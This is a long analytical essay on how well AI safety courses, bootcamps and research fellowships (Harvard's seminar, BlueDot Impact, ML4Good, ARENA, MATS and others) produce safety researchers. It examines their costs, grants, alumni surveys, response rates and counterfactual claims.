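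Some students drew other conclusions. One concluded that alignment is closely tied to capabilities, so people who study capabilities should follow safety research because it can make models better as well as safer. Whether that counts as a success depends on what the student goes on to build. Another came to take some misalignment risks more seriously but still expected the main near-term harms to be job losses, scams and cyberattacks.

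Rinberg's own survey is less reliable. Only 21 of 69 students replied, and he had ChatGPT summarise the answers with very little editing. The summary records that the course confirmed some students' existing interests instead of redirecting them, but it gives no numbers, so we can't tell how common that was.

None of this evidence measures careers, because the evaluation records what students thought in December 2025, when the undergraduates who had just started their final year had yet to choose a job or doctoral programme. The answers are also anonymous, so nobody can match them to what each student did later. The interest forms would be a better starting point for a study, since they name people who wanted to take the course, including about 200 who did not take it. With the applicants' consent, Harvard could look up both groups in a few years. Differences in ability and commitment would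 make a fair comparison difficult, but funders would learn more about careers from even a rough one than from another set of satisfaction scores.

Many students also thought the course had helped them find research to do. Of the 30 who answered a question for graduate students about whether the course had pointed them to a possible dissertation topic or laboratory, 23 chose "excellent". This measure is closer to a career outcome than general satisfaction is, and Harvard could easily follow it up by checking how many of the projects turned into published papers or dissertation chapters.

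### Courses at other universities

Harvard was not the first university to offer such a course. When Barak asked for suggestions, Elad Hazan replied that he had taught one at Princeton about two years earlier, and others mentioned courses at Toronto and Stanford. More recently, UMass' *CS 690S* (2026) describes a three-credit course on alignment, and University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) describes a set of lectures and exercises for master's students in Germany.

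Course requirements differ considerably. In CS120, taught in autumn 2024 (Stanford, 2024), students took a weekly quiz on the reading and lectures. The final project made up a third of the grade, and reviews of two other students' work made up a tenth. For the project, students could run experiments, write a literature review or make policy recommendations, which opened the course to people who did not program. Harvard enforced its reading only lightly, and Rinberg later wished the enforcement had been slightly stricter. Weekly quizzes would show whether students had understood the papers, but without a test at the start they can't show how much of that understanding came from the course.

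Peter Henderson's newer seminar at Princeton, *COS 598A* (2025), covers questions such as whether current safeguards on AI systems are sufficient. A reader who recommended the seminar to Barak singled out its debates about papers for making students engage more deeply. Such debates would partly address the Harvard student's complaint, because someone has to argue that the paper is wrong.

A mathematics course began in Toronto in September 2026. Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026) limits enrolment to 60 students, who can attend in person or by video. The course is free to students from the institute's sponsoring and affiliated universities and costs others 500 Canadian dollars. It has no formal prerequisites, the grade depends entirely on a final project, and each student should aim to make a new contribution to the field by December. Its open enrolment makes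 it a useful contrast with Harvard. If the Toronto students do comparable work without passing an entrance test, selection probably explains less of Harvard's results than it appears to.

Rinberg doubts that his course would have gone as well with ordinary undergraduates. The staff relied on students who wanted to learn, cared little about grades and could work from vague instructions. This limits the argument that course credit reaches people who are not already convinced. With four assistants, it may be hard to run a course that is open to everyone and also asks students to produce research in a single term.

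Companies support some of these courses as well as supplying speakers. The University of California San Diego, in *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025), thanks the AI company Thinking Machines for giving students access to Tinker, a tool they used to adjust models for homework and projects. The university adds that sponsors have no influence on content or grading. Students need access to language models to learn to test them, and a professor without a large grant has few other ways to provide it.

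Counting courses is an unreliable way to measure the field's growth because the count depends on what people call AI safety. Stanford's list of AI safety courses includes robot autonomy, navigation and feedback control, as well as a course on the law and policy of governing AI. Engineers have taught some of these subjects for decades. A student who learns to verify an aircraft's control system has a valuable skill, but might never have heard the arguments that lead people to work on advanced AI.

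### Grants for new courses

Open Philanthropy set up a programme to pay for the time professors need to prepare courses on new subjects. Its published terms allowed academics to use the money for summer salary, relief from other teaching, graduate assistants and up to $10,000 for guest speakers. A typical grant to a mid-career academic would be roughly $30,000 to $50,000. The programme's list of topics included AI alignment, biological risks, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that today's decisions should give significant weight to the long-term future.

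Most of the individual grants were small. Open Philanthropy's *University of Washington* (2022) records $15,524 for a course on the philosophy of AI, and its *University of Utah* (2023) records $31,773 for Daniel Brown's course on human-AI alignment. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Illinois $58,141 for "Computation and Humanity's Future", in which the philosopher Ben Levinstein would cover alignment among other topics. It gave the University of Southern California $33,000 over two years for a course on longtermism, so that grant does not belong in a total for AI safety.

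Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant to Princeton, $500,000 over four years, for course development, teaching and research by two of Elad Hazan's graduate students, Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen. The money was meant to help them explore a move from optimisation algorithms to alignment. An evaluator could assess this grant better than most programmes in this field, because it supported two particular people whose earlier subject is on record, and a lasting change in what they publish would be visible. The evaluator would still have to judge whether they would have moved anyway, since many machine learning researchers became interested in alignment during those years.

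The small grants cost little per student if the courses are repeated. If a professor teaches the Utah course three times, to 30 students each time, the grant comes to about $350 per student, while MATS spends more than $19,000 on each fellow's stipend alone. The university pays for most of the teaching, which is much of the appeal for a donor. But the average student in these courses is far less likely to enter the field than the average MATS fellow. The grant also costs three times as much per student if the course runs only once. Open Philanthropy said it would like grantees to teach their courses at least three more times but did not require it.

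After each course, grantees had to send the funder their syllabus, enrolment figures, student evaluations and about half a page on their experience of teaching it. The funder did not ask what students did afterwards. Its stated preference for courses with large enrolments may have favoured introductory lectures over the kind of small research class Rinberg describes.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still funds teaching. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice to researchers at the University of Washington, describes a broad call for applications that includes courses and seminars. In a comment on Rinberg's account, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker also invited faculty and graduate students at other research universities to run a version of the Harvard seminar, and said the organisation might help with administrative costs. Rinberg says he was already talking to people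 who wanted to start similar courses, but no university appears to have announced that it has accepted the offer.

Money may not be the main obstacle. Harvard had a professor who could fill a term with well-known speakers and an assistant who was willing to give the course much of his time. Rinberg thinks the speakers matter less than people assume and that a similar course with less famous guests could still be very worthwhile. But he says the course would not have gone well without assistants willing to work long hours. Another university could save some of that time by reusing the assignments, marking criteria and recorded lectures that Harvard has published. The Toronto course already recommends Barak's lecture notes to its students, along with notes from courses at Cornell and Toronto.

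### Textbooks and recent papers

A textbook should make a course depend less on an exceptional professor. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, is free online and written for readers from any discipline. It begins with the main catastrophic risks and the basics of machine learning, then draws on safety engineering, the study of complex systems, ethics, game theory and governance. The Toronto mathematics course suggests it as reading. The AI Safety Atlas, a free textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, is closer to a technical syllabus, with chapters on topics such as evaluations, interpretability and the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

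Hendrycks's book also has an online cohort course. According to *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, participants first work through the material and then do a project, meeting their cohort online for one or two hours a week to discuss progress. The project can be a short report on a question that interests them or a critique of claims about AI safety that they disagree with. The organisers try to group people by experience and may offer a faster track that omits the first two weeks, on AI fundamentals and catastrophic risks. Anyone who attends the first phase and submits a project gets a certificate. Unlike a university grade, the certificate does not depend on the quality of the work.

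The Harvard course had no textbook. For the class on how developers train language models, Barak assigned five papers from 2022 to 2025, and one student noticed that he sometimes chose papers published the same week. This kept the course up to date with research. In summer 2025, for example, applicants had to replicate emergent misalignment, a result first reported early that year, which a textbook printed in 2024 could not have included.

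Relying on new papers also had drawbacks for students. One student, who found that people began to skim early when a week's reading exceeded 150 pages, asked for excerpts. Others wanted to receive the reading sooner. It is also hard to tell which results in new papers will last, since few people have yet tried to reproduce them. That may be one reason a student felt that the course treated industry research as settled.

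Some topics have few suitable papers to assign. *About This Course* (2024), the introduction to a graduate course on alignment, explains that the instructor would use student presentations for subjects with a large published literature, such as robustness and interpretability. Other subjects would need lectures, because nobody had yet organised them in a form accessible to AI researchers, and most had never been part of such a course. A good textbook organises this material and can save later instructors from having to do it themselves.

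The two approaches suit different parts of the subject. Ideas from safety engineering and the reasons competing companies might neglect safety change slowly enough for a book. Methods of training and testing models can go out of date within a year or two, too quickly for an instructor to rely on a book. An online text like the Atlas can be updated one chapter at a time, as long as somebody keeps paying its authors. Barak's students have produced something in between by publishing free notes on each lecture, which together cover the course and change every year.

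A textbook's effects are harder to measure than a course's. Its authors do not know who their readers are, and someone who downloads the book may read all of it or never open it. Adoption by a university course is stronger evidence, because a lecturer has compared the book with the alternatives. But including it on a suggested reading list, like the one in Toronto, does not show that students used it.

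Research on open textbooks in other subjects offers some guidance. *Efficacy of Open Textbook Adoption on Learning Performance and Course Withdrawal Rates* (Clinton and Khan, 2019) combined 22 studies, covering about 100,000 students, that compared free, openly licensed textbooks with commercial ones. Students learned about equally well from both. In the smaller group of studies that recorded withdrawals, the odds of dropping the course were about 29% lower for students with open textbooks.

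The first finding is evidence that free textbooks are not generally worse, but it does not show that either AI safety textbook is good, since the average covers many books in established subjects with settled content. The second finding applies less well to AI safety. Free textbooks plausibly help students stay on a course because some would otherwise struggle to buy the book or try to manage without it. In AI safety, the usual alternative to a textbook is a list of research papers, which are nearly always free too, so a textbook would help students stay only if it were easier to follow.

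A university with two sections of the same course could test whether students learn more from a textbook or from recent papers. It would assign students to the sections at random, give one section the textbook and the other the papers, and set both the same exam. The exam should include a paper that neither section has seen, because researchers in this field spend much of their careers reading results newer than any textbook.

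## Follow-up surveys of online courses and bootcamps

An online cohort course gives people deadlines and company for reading they could do alone. Applicants fill in a form about their background and plans, and the organisers divide those they accept into discussion groups. Participants often do exercises as well as reading before each meeting. Many courses finish with a project, such as a short report or a small experiment, and some organisers then help people find jobs or give them money to change career.

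In November 2026 BlueDot Impact was offering four of these courses for free. Most people begin with AGI Strategy, which covers where AI is heading and what would make it go well. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) They then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. Complete beginners can take a 90-minute introduction first, and people who have already decided to work on AI safety can apply for in-person programmes. BlueDot Impact has also tried a four-day "Context Week" to help people understand the field and decide how to contribute. It offers grants of up to $20,000 for testing an idea, and of $20,000 to $200,000 for leaving a job to enter the field.

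The courses were much less developed in 2022. They had a fixed reading list and discussion plans made up of a few open-ended questions, and staff who were short of facilitators sent last-minute messages to people they knew. By 2024, BlueDot was paying "teaching fellows" to lead five to ten courses each, after testing them in a mock discussion. Participants ticked off each reading on BlueDot's website, and staff broke up groups with low attendance so that the people who kept coming had others to talk to.

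Free online courses that anyone can join typically lose most of the people who sign up, but BlueDot keeps far more of them. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project, up from 36% in the March course. BlueDot rated 56% of the submitted projects as high-quality, so just over a quarter of participants produced a high-quality project.

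Facilitated groups probably explain part of the difference, since people are more likely to do the reading if others expect to discuss it with them. But BlueDot's participants had also taken the trouble to apply, and staff had selected them, so we can't tell from these figures how much each factor contributed. An organiser could test the effect of the groups by randomly giving some accepted applicants a group and the rest only the reading list.

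### The 2022 alignment course

Completion rates are weak evidence about careers. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* looks at what happened to people accepted on its second alignment course, which cost about £440 per student. BlueDot received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. One of the two people who ran the course wrote the study.

The application forms asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety and career plans. From these, BlueDot estimated that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when it accepted them. In January 2024 it surveyed alumni and searched each person's LinkedIn profile, personal website and blog posts for signs of safety work. It concluded that 123 of them were now working roughly full-time on AI safety, 105 more than at the start.

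BlueDot then reread what those 105 people had written in 2022. Eighty-five had said they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, either because they intended to do something else or because they had no career plans. BlueDot compared the plans of these 20 with what they had done since, read their survey answers, and judged that most of the 20 would not be working in AI safety without the course.

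| Situation | People | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety in 2022 | 18 | Application form |
| Redirected: no stated interest in 2022, in the field by 2024 | 20 | Form, online search and survey answers |
| Accelerated: wanted to enter in 2022, in the field by 2024 | 85 | Form, online search and survey answers |
| Not found to be working full-time on AI safety by 2024 | 219 | Online search and survey |

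The table, like BlueDot's subtraction, is based on the assumption that all 18 people who started in the field were still in it. If some had left, there would be more than 105 newcomers.

The study is also inconsistent about how many of the 20 would not be in the field without the course, first giving "most" and then, in its conclusion, all 20. At £440 each, 342 students cost about £150,000, which is £7,500 per redirected person if all 20 count and £13,700 if only 11 do, the smallest majority. Even the higher figure is slightly less than the stipend MATS pays one fellow. Neither figure includes what later programmes spent on training the same people.

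BlueDot gives 123 as 37% of 342, but it is 36%. More importantly, 342 is the number of offers made, including any to people who never started or finished the course. BlueDot admits that in 2022 it did not know who was doing the reading and often did not know who attended. Someone who accepted a place, came once and joined a safety organisation the next year would count among the 123.

There is still a good reason to use the larger denominator. Counting only people who finished would exclude those the course had bored or discouraged, and its results would look better the more of them it lost. Medical researchers often count every patient they assigned to a treatment, including those who stopped taking it, for much the same reason. But BlueDot should then describe the 342 as people who received an offer and not call the 123 "graduates".

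The study gives no response rate for the survey. This is a fairly small problem for the total of 123, because BlueDot searched online for everyone, whether or not they replied. Someone who ignored the survey and had no online presence would count as not working in safety, so the total could be a little low. It could also be a little high, since a blog post about alignment does not show that its author works on it full-time.

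The missing response rate is a bigger problem for the 85. BlueDot says their survey answers describe how the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them, but it does not say how many of the 85 answered or how much sooner they found a role. BlueDot counts all 85 as accelerated, though the course may have put a few of them months ahead while others would have started the same job on the same day without it.

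### Other explanations for the rise

BlueDot announced the study in a post titled *2022 AI Alignment Course: 5→37% working on AI safety* (2024). By BlueDot's own account, most of that increase would have happened eventually without the course. Only 20 of the 105 newcomers needed the course to enter the field, which is about 6 percentage points of the 31-point rise.

The 20 may include people who would have changed their plans anyway. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and over the next year AI safety became a subject for newspapers and heads of government. Safety organisations were hiring, and the British government set up an institute to test advanced models. Someone planning a different career in January 2022 had several new reasons to reconsider by January 2024, whether or not they had taken a course. Comparing a person's old plans with their new job attributes the effect of all these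 reasons to BlueDot.

The application form is also an imperfect record of what people intended. All 20 applied for a course on AI alignment, so they must have had some interest in it, and a person with no career plan is easier to redirect than one who has settled on medicine. The 85, on the other hand, had an obvious reason to say they wanted to work in AI safety, since they were applying for a course on it. A few of them may have been less committed than they sounded, and the course may have influenced them more than BlueDot assumes.

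Jamie Bernardi, who ran the 2022 course with the study's author, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the subject already interests them. He concluded that "you'll never know the counterfactual of which steps they took because of your course". Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, quotes him in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), her audit of 17 programmes.

He is right about individuals, but an evaluator could estimate the course's effect on the whole group by also following up rejected applicants, much as Harvard could with its interest forms. BlueDot made no offer to 108 people in 2022, and they lived through the same two years of news and hiring as the participants. They were presumably weaker applicants on average, so the comparison would overstate the course's effect. Thomas-Walters found that neither BlueDot nor any other programme she audited has published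 such a comparison.

### The claim of 25% within six months

BlueDot now makes a simpler claim on its website, that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". Thomas-Walters found no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no explanation of how the figure was calculated, and the website still gave none of these in mid-November 2026.

The 2022 study has problems, but it is much better evidence because it reports how many people it covers, how BlueDot looked for them and what they had to be doing to count. Comparing the two figures can't show whether the courses have improved, because the 2022 figure covers everyone who received an offer and counts full-time AI safety work within about two years, whereas the other covers "graduates" and counts "impactful roles" within six months.

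The definition matters because the claim seems hard to reconcile with other figures. BlueDot says it has more than 10,000 alumni, so a quarter would be more than 2,500 people. But 80,000 Hours says nearly 1,000 alumni work full-time in safety, and BlueDot's Dewi Erwan estimates that only two to three thousand people in the world work full-time on making AI go well. The claim could still be true if it covers only recent courses, includes biosecurity jobs, excludes the many alumni who did not finish, or counts people living on a BlueDot grant while they look for a job. Readers would draw very different conclusions about the courses in each case.

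Universities routinely publish the share of graduates whose outcomes they know, even when it is unflattering. The University of Michigan School of Information's *2026 MADS Employment Report* (2026), which covers an online master's degree in data science, states at the start that 150 students graduated in 2025 and adds that the school knows the outcomes of only 33% of them. Readers can therefore see that the report's percentages rest on about 50 people and treat them with caution.

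### ML4Good's camps

Bootcamps reach fewer people than online courses and spend more on each of them. ML4Good's founder started in 2022 by trying hackathons, talks, online courses and a bootcamp, and decided the bootcamp was the cheapest way to get people to commit to AI safety full-time. ML4Good (2026) now runs eight-day residential camps for about 20 people at a time. Tuition, meals and accommodation are free, but participants pay for their own travel. There is one track for people with a technical background and another for those heading towards policy, strategy, operations, media or field-building.

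*Experience report ML4Good bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*, a participant's account, describes full days that started at nine in the morning. The camp used the AI Safety Atlas as its main book, and participants had to read the first three chapters before they came.

A typical ML4Good round attracts 130 to 150 applications, about seven for each place. Staff interview around 40 applicants for 15 minutes each and accept half of them. They added the interview because language models had made written applications harder to judge, and they use it mainly to ask about motivation and plans. This sensibly avoids wasting places on people who only want a free week of programming, but applicants with strong motivation and clear plans are also more likely to enter the field without a camp. ML4Good also looks for people who have already taken a first step, such as completing a BlueDot course.

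An average camp costs about €30,000, or €1,500 per participant. The largest expense is staff, including teachers, teaching assistants and a cook, followed by the venue.

| Camp | Cost | Participants | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the cheapest | €22,000 | 20 | €1,100 |
| Average | €30,000 | 20 | €1,500 |
| Most expensive | €40,000 | 26, of 30 planned | €1,540 |

These budgets may leave out the salaries of permanent staff, who also have to choose participants and plan the next camp. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Open Philanthropy's money, lists a grant of £709,496 to ML4Good over two years. If ML4Good ran twelve camps a year, the most it has run in a year, they would cost €720,000 over two years at the average price, somewhat less than the grant.

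At roughly €1.15 to the pound, an average ML4Good camp costs as much as BlueDot spent in 2022 to redirect three or four people, using BlueDot's more generous estimate. To match BlueDot's cost per person redirected, about one in six ML4Good participants would have to be people who would not otherwise have entered the field. That is a demanding target for a programme that selects for motivation, though this comparison excludes any benefit from participants entering the field earlier or choosing better roles.

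ML4Good assessed its own impact for a funding application but did not initially publish the result. It published the assessment the day before commenting on Thomas-Walters's audit, which did not cover ML4Good, and said in the comment that the audit had prompted it to publish. According to the comment, the assessment gives the alumni survey's response rate, estimates outcomes for people who did not reply, and reports a cost per outcome that includes overheads. ML4Good also chose its measures of success before sending out the survey. Of the 17 programmes in the audit, only two publish a response rate and only one publishes a full cost per outcome.

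Estimating what happened to people who did not reply is better than leaving them out, but it depends on an assumption about how they differ from those who did. ML4Good makes applicants agree to complete later surveys, which should reduce the number of people whose outcomes it has to estimate. It also chose its measures in advance, which prevents staff from trying several definitions of success and reporting the one that gives the highest figure. This protection is only partial, because ML4Good chose the measures after the camps, when staff probably knew how some alumni were doing. It has not yet published a comparison with rejected applicants but says it will aim to make one for its next cohort.

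### ARENA's surveys and job offers

ARENA surveys participants before the bootcamp and again on the last day. Its eighth round, in London in May and June 2026, drew 571 applications, up from about 370 in the previous round. The report gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another, but 35 fits better with the 27 people who attended and the eight who could not. One participant left early, and the 26 who finished all answered both surveys, so the results for this group are not skewed by missing replies.

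Participants rated their own skills out of ten. The average rose from 3.7 to 7.3 for testing language models and from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Gains were larger on more specific questions. For example, confidence in building one standard type of reinforcement-learning program rose from 2.9 to 7.6.

People who have just finished a hard course may overrate their skills, and they may also have misjudged them at the start. ARENA tried to check participants' initial ratings by asking them on the last day how accurate those ratings had been. Most said they were about right, two said they were too high, and a significant minority said they were too low. Participants who initially rated themselves too low would appear to have learned more than they had. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, so it could measure learning more directly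 by giving participants a comparable test at the end.

The survey also asked participants how long they would have needed to learn the material by themselves, which they could have done because ARENA's exercises are free online. They estimated 9.6 weeks on average, so the five-week bootcamp saved them a little over a month by their own estimates. One participant said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than speed. If others felt the same, they would never have done the work alone, and the time saved understates how much the bootcamp helped them.

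ARENA's account of jobs is unusually candid:

| Situation on the last day | Participants |
|---|---|
| Full-time safety job due to start within four months | 6 |
| In at least one hiring process for such a job | 6 |
| Applying for such jobs | 8 |
| Planning to apply later | 5 |
| Heading for a related field | 1 |

Six ARENA participants (23%) had a full-time safety job by the end of the course, but according to the report, all six had received their offers before it began. The course therefore did not get them hired, though it may have made them better at those jobs.

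This is partly due to whom ARENA admits. It advertises mainly to people who already know something about AI safety, and one of its main selection criteria is how likely applicants are to pursue a safety career. Eight of the 26 came from safety work or fellowships. ARENA says it aims to help such people progress faster, so it doesn't need to claim that it brought them into the field.

The second row of the table has the better evidence that ARENA helps people find jobs. Two of the six people in hiring processes were there as a direct result of spending the five weeks at ARENA and the safety research centre that hosts it. That is a small number, and neither had a job yet. But ARENA recorded how each of those two openings came about, so a later survey could ask whether the person was hired and how long they would otherwise have kept looking.

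## Alumni surveys of mentored research fellowships

Unlike bootcamp exercises, research fellowships begin with a question that nobody has answered yet, and beginners find it hard to tell which questions are worth three months of work. LASR Labs, a London programme in which teams of three or four write a paper together, has participants spend their first week criticising possible projects, because learning to judge them well often takes years. At MATS, the way fellows get a project depends on the mentor. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, Anthropic's researchers pitch projects to their fellows, who have about a week to try them before choosing. Mentors in a group that builds tests of cyber-defence assign the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it.

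Once the project starts, a mentor can correct the fellow's mistakes as they happen, such as an exciting result that comes from a bug, while the facilitator of a cohort course can explain other people's papers. MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages between meetings. Some mentors give only broad advice, and one biosecurity specialist warns applicants, "I will not debug code." MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly to help with planning and stalled work.

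Fellows also share an office, meals and often housing with people doing similar research, some of whom become their collaborators. After ten weeks or more, a mentor knows far more about how a fellow works than an interviewer could learn. The mentor can use that knowledge to write a reference or hire the fellow. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, which describes a five-month programme in Berkeley, quotes Aryan Bhatt, who had a mentor from Redwood Research and now runs a team there. Constellation expects many fellows to join participating organisations. For those employers, the fellowship is partly a long job trial, so some placements may replace internships or ordinary hiring.

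Most MATS fellows stay much longer than the ten or twelve weeks of the main programme. In 2025, MATS reported that 75 of 98 fellows were continuing into a six-month extension, and extensions now last up to a year. MATS estimates that fellows spend about 60% of their total time in the extension. For the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS offers $5,000 a month during the main programme and $7,680 a month during the extension, so a six-month extension costs $46,080 per fellow in stipends alone.

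Fellows who took the 2024 extension told MATS that they had only begun to build momentum by the end of the first ten weeks, and many said it was during the extension that they produced work outsiders could judge. But the extension complicates any evaluation, because a fellow may have had a year of paid research by the time she looks for a job. A fair comparison would be with what she could have achieved in the same year elsewhere.

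### The first four cohorts

In 2024, MATS reported on a survey of alumni from its first four cohorts. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%, and 78% of respondents were working on alignment. Few programmes publish a response rate, so readers can examine this result more closely than most.

When MATS asked about publications, 78% of respondents again said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Combining the two answers hides most of the information, because "possibly" commits a respondent to very little. Suppose "possibly" means a 25% chance that the paper would not exist, and "probably" means a 75% chance. MATS would then be responsible for about 20% of the publications if everyone in the 78% had chosen "possibly", and about 59% if they had all chosen "probably". MATS could narrow this range by reporting the two answers separately.

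Even a confident answer covers only one paper, not a career. A fellow can truthfully say she would not have written her paper without MATS, even if she would otherwise have written a different safety paper with her doctoral supervisor. Answers about speed are closer to the programme's main aim. Ten per cent of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

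Founders gave more specific answers. Marius Hobbhahn wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland thought that something like the research agenda of his organisation, Timaeus, would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. An evaluator could check these accounts with co-founders and early donors, but could not do so for an anonymous answer of "possibly". However, MATS chose which founders to quote and had an obvious reason to select favourable accounts.

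About 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most important finding in the report, because people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That is a reasonable suspicion, but willingness to forgo a stipend is weak evidence for it. MATS also provides housing and food, and some alumni who named a low minimum stipend explained that they had savings or a job to return to. Someone willing to go unpaid to work with a good mentor may also need that mentor badly. Funders can therefore learn more from the 30% figure about how much MATS has to pay fellows than about whether fellows need MATS.

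MATS got better evidence by asking its winter 2023–24 cohort, at the start, what they would otherwise have done that winter. Twenty-four per cent expected to do alignment research without a mentor, 13% to do it with one, 21% to work for a technology company outside alignment, and 13% to take classes. So up to 37% would have spent the winter on alignment research anyway. These answers were predictions, but participants gave them before a good mentor or a job offer could make them feel indebted to the programme. The question covers only one winter, though, and a student who would have spent it in class might still have entered the field a year later.

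### The people who did not reply

A response rate of 46% means that MATS sent the first survey to about 156 people and did not hear from about 84 of them. The silent group is larger than the group that answered, so it has more influence on the true placement rate:

Share of all alumni working on alignment = (0.46 × 78%) + (0.54 × share of non-respondents working on alignment)

| Share of non-respondents working on alignment | Share of all alumni working on alignment |
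|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 39%, half the rate among respondents | 57% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 78%, the same rate as respondents | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

The first and last rows are extreme cases, and neither is likely. People who have left the field have less reason to open an email from MATS and may find it awkward to reply, so the true share was probably below 78%. Some alumni with demanding safety jobs will also have ignored the survey, which would bring the true share closer to 78%. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, most alumni would still have been working on it.

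MATS could have replaced much of this guesswork by looking up the missing 84 people online, as BlueDot Impact did for everyone accepted on its 2022 course. The search would have taken a day or two of staff time.

Missing responses are an even more serious problem in a smaller group. About five months after the 2024 extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of its 36 participants. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work and three had no job. Depending on what the other 18 were doing, the full-time share for the whole group could be from 31% to 81%.

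MATS's account of these 18 people is more useful than the 61% figure. Six were doing independent research, which often depends on a series of grants, and four were pursuing a doctorate. Many participants had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and did. One person joined such a company in a technical role outside safety. Three people were unemployed, which MATS called a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme, and it planned more career coaching.

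Mentors had been more optimistic when they assessed 56 fellows from the main programme that preceded this extension. They thought 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team within a year. The follow-up took place slightly before that year ended, and fellows who could get an offer may choose to do something else. Still, the difference is a good reason to collect data on the jobs fellows actually take as well as predictions.

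### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. An analysis by MATS, which names no author, covers 106 of them, from the fourth cohort onwards. MATS prepared it while reviewing how it selects fellows. It includes a count of the ways in which alumni thought the programme had helped them:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Greater research or technical skill | 32 |
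| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill has the highest count in this table, although MATS's written summary states that connections and a stronger résumé "dominate the list" and that alumni named skills less often. The summary is defensible only if we group the answers about résumés, connections and references, which add up to 75. But the six counts total 126, more than the number of respondents, so at least a few people gave several answers and the 75 may count some of them more than once.

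These kinds of help affect the field differently. A fellow who becomes a better researcher will do better work for whoever hires her. If she only gets a stronger résumé, she may just get a job that would have gone to someone equally good. Connections and references are somewhere in between, since they can help an employer find a suitable person it would have missed.

The employment figures are harder to believe. The table shows that between 83% and 100% of respondents in each of the nine groups worked at an AI safety organisation, but the written summary gives a range of 50% to over 80%. The table also shows that between 50% and 100% of each group worked at a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced models. These percentages correspond to about 101 of the 106 respondents at safety organisations and 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 people must be counted in both columns.

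Some overlap is reasonable, since a safety researcher at Anthropic could belong in both columns. But the frontier-lab figure is surprisingly high for a programme whose 2024 extension had produced no clear success of that kind. This may be because 33 of the 106 came from the summer 2025 cohort or its extension. They had barely finished the main programme or were still at MATS, and some may have given their mentor's company as their employer. Until MATS explains how it classified people, neither column should count as a placement rate.

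The groups are also very small, with 4 to 20 people each. In the smallest group, one person changes any percentage by 25 points. Publication rates fall from 70–100% in the three oldest groups to 33–40% in the two newest, but the newest fellows had had little time to publish, so the drop isn't evidence of a decline in quality.

MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. It does not give a response rate, but if it sent the survey to all 446 fellows it has counted, the rate was about 28%, much lower than for the first survey. A larger number of replies can therefore be weaker evidence if the number of alumni has grown faster than the number of replies.

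### The 80% figure and Clay's profiles

In its advertising, MATS uses a simpler figure. In 2025 it claimed that 80% of alumni who graduated before that year were working on AI safety or security. In January 2026 it wrote that approximately 80% of alumni were doing so, without the date restriction. The restriction was useful because it excluded recent fellows, many of whom were still in an extension that MATS was paying for. MATS does not explain in either announcement how it knows what its alumni are doing or how it treated those it could not find.

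Chris Clay, an outside researcher, found about the same figure for a much wider group. His *Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA, Pivotal and the policy programmes at GovAI and IAPS. About 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Thomas-Walters dates Clay's post to January 2024, but that looks too early, because one reader compared its 218 MATS profiles with a total of 446 alumni, which MATS did not reach until well after 2024.

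Clay asks readers to treat the 80% as a rough indication. He produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and judged for himself who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. The profiles he collected include people who were still in a fellowship at the time. They also cover only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is a third to a half of all alumni. If none of the other alumni worked in AI safety, the true share would be 27–40%.

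That is far too pessimistic, but the missing alumni probably do differ from the others. Someone who has moved to a bank may remove the fellowship from her profile because it means nothing to her new colleagues. The reader who noticed the gap in the MATS total thought this explanation was more likely, but also suggested that some senior safety researchers leave the fellowship out to avoid unwanted messages.

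The match between the two figures does not strongly confirm either, because a third of Clay's profiles belong to MATS alumni and both counts may miss people who have drifted away. MATS is also more prestigious than most fellowships, so its alumni probably do better than average. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* similarly describes a true average much above 80% as unlikely and gives reasons to expect a lower one, especially for short or remote programmes.

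Clay's data are better suited to showing how people move between fellowships, since he could read this directly from each profile. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Among ERA's 84 fellows, 17 did another fellowship afterwards and 8 had done one before, whereas among the 218 from MATS, 15 did another afterwards and 33 had done one before. ERA seems to be an earlier step for many people, even though it was also meant to lead directly to jobs.

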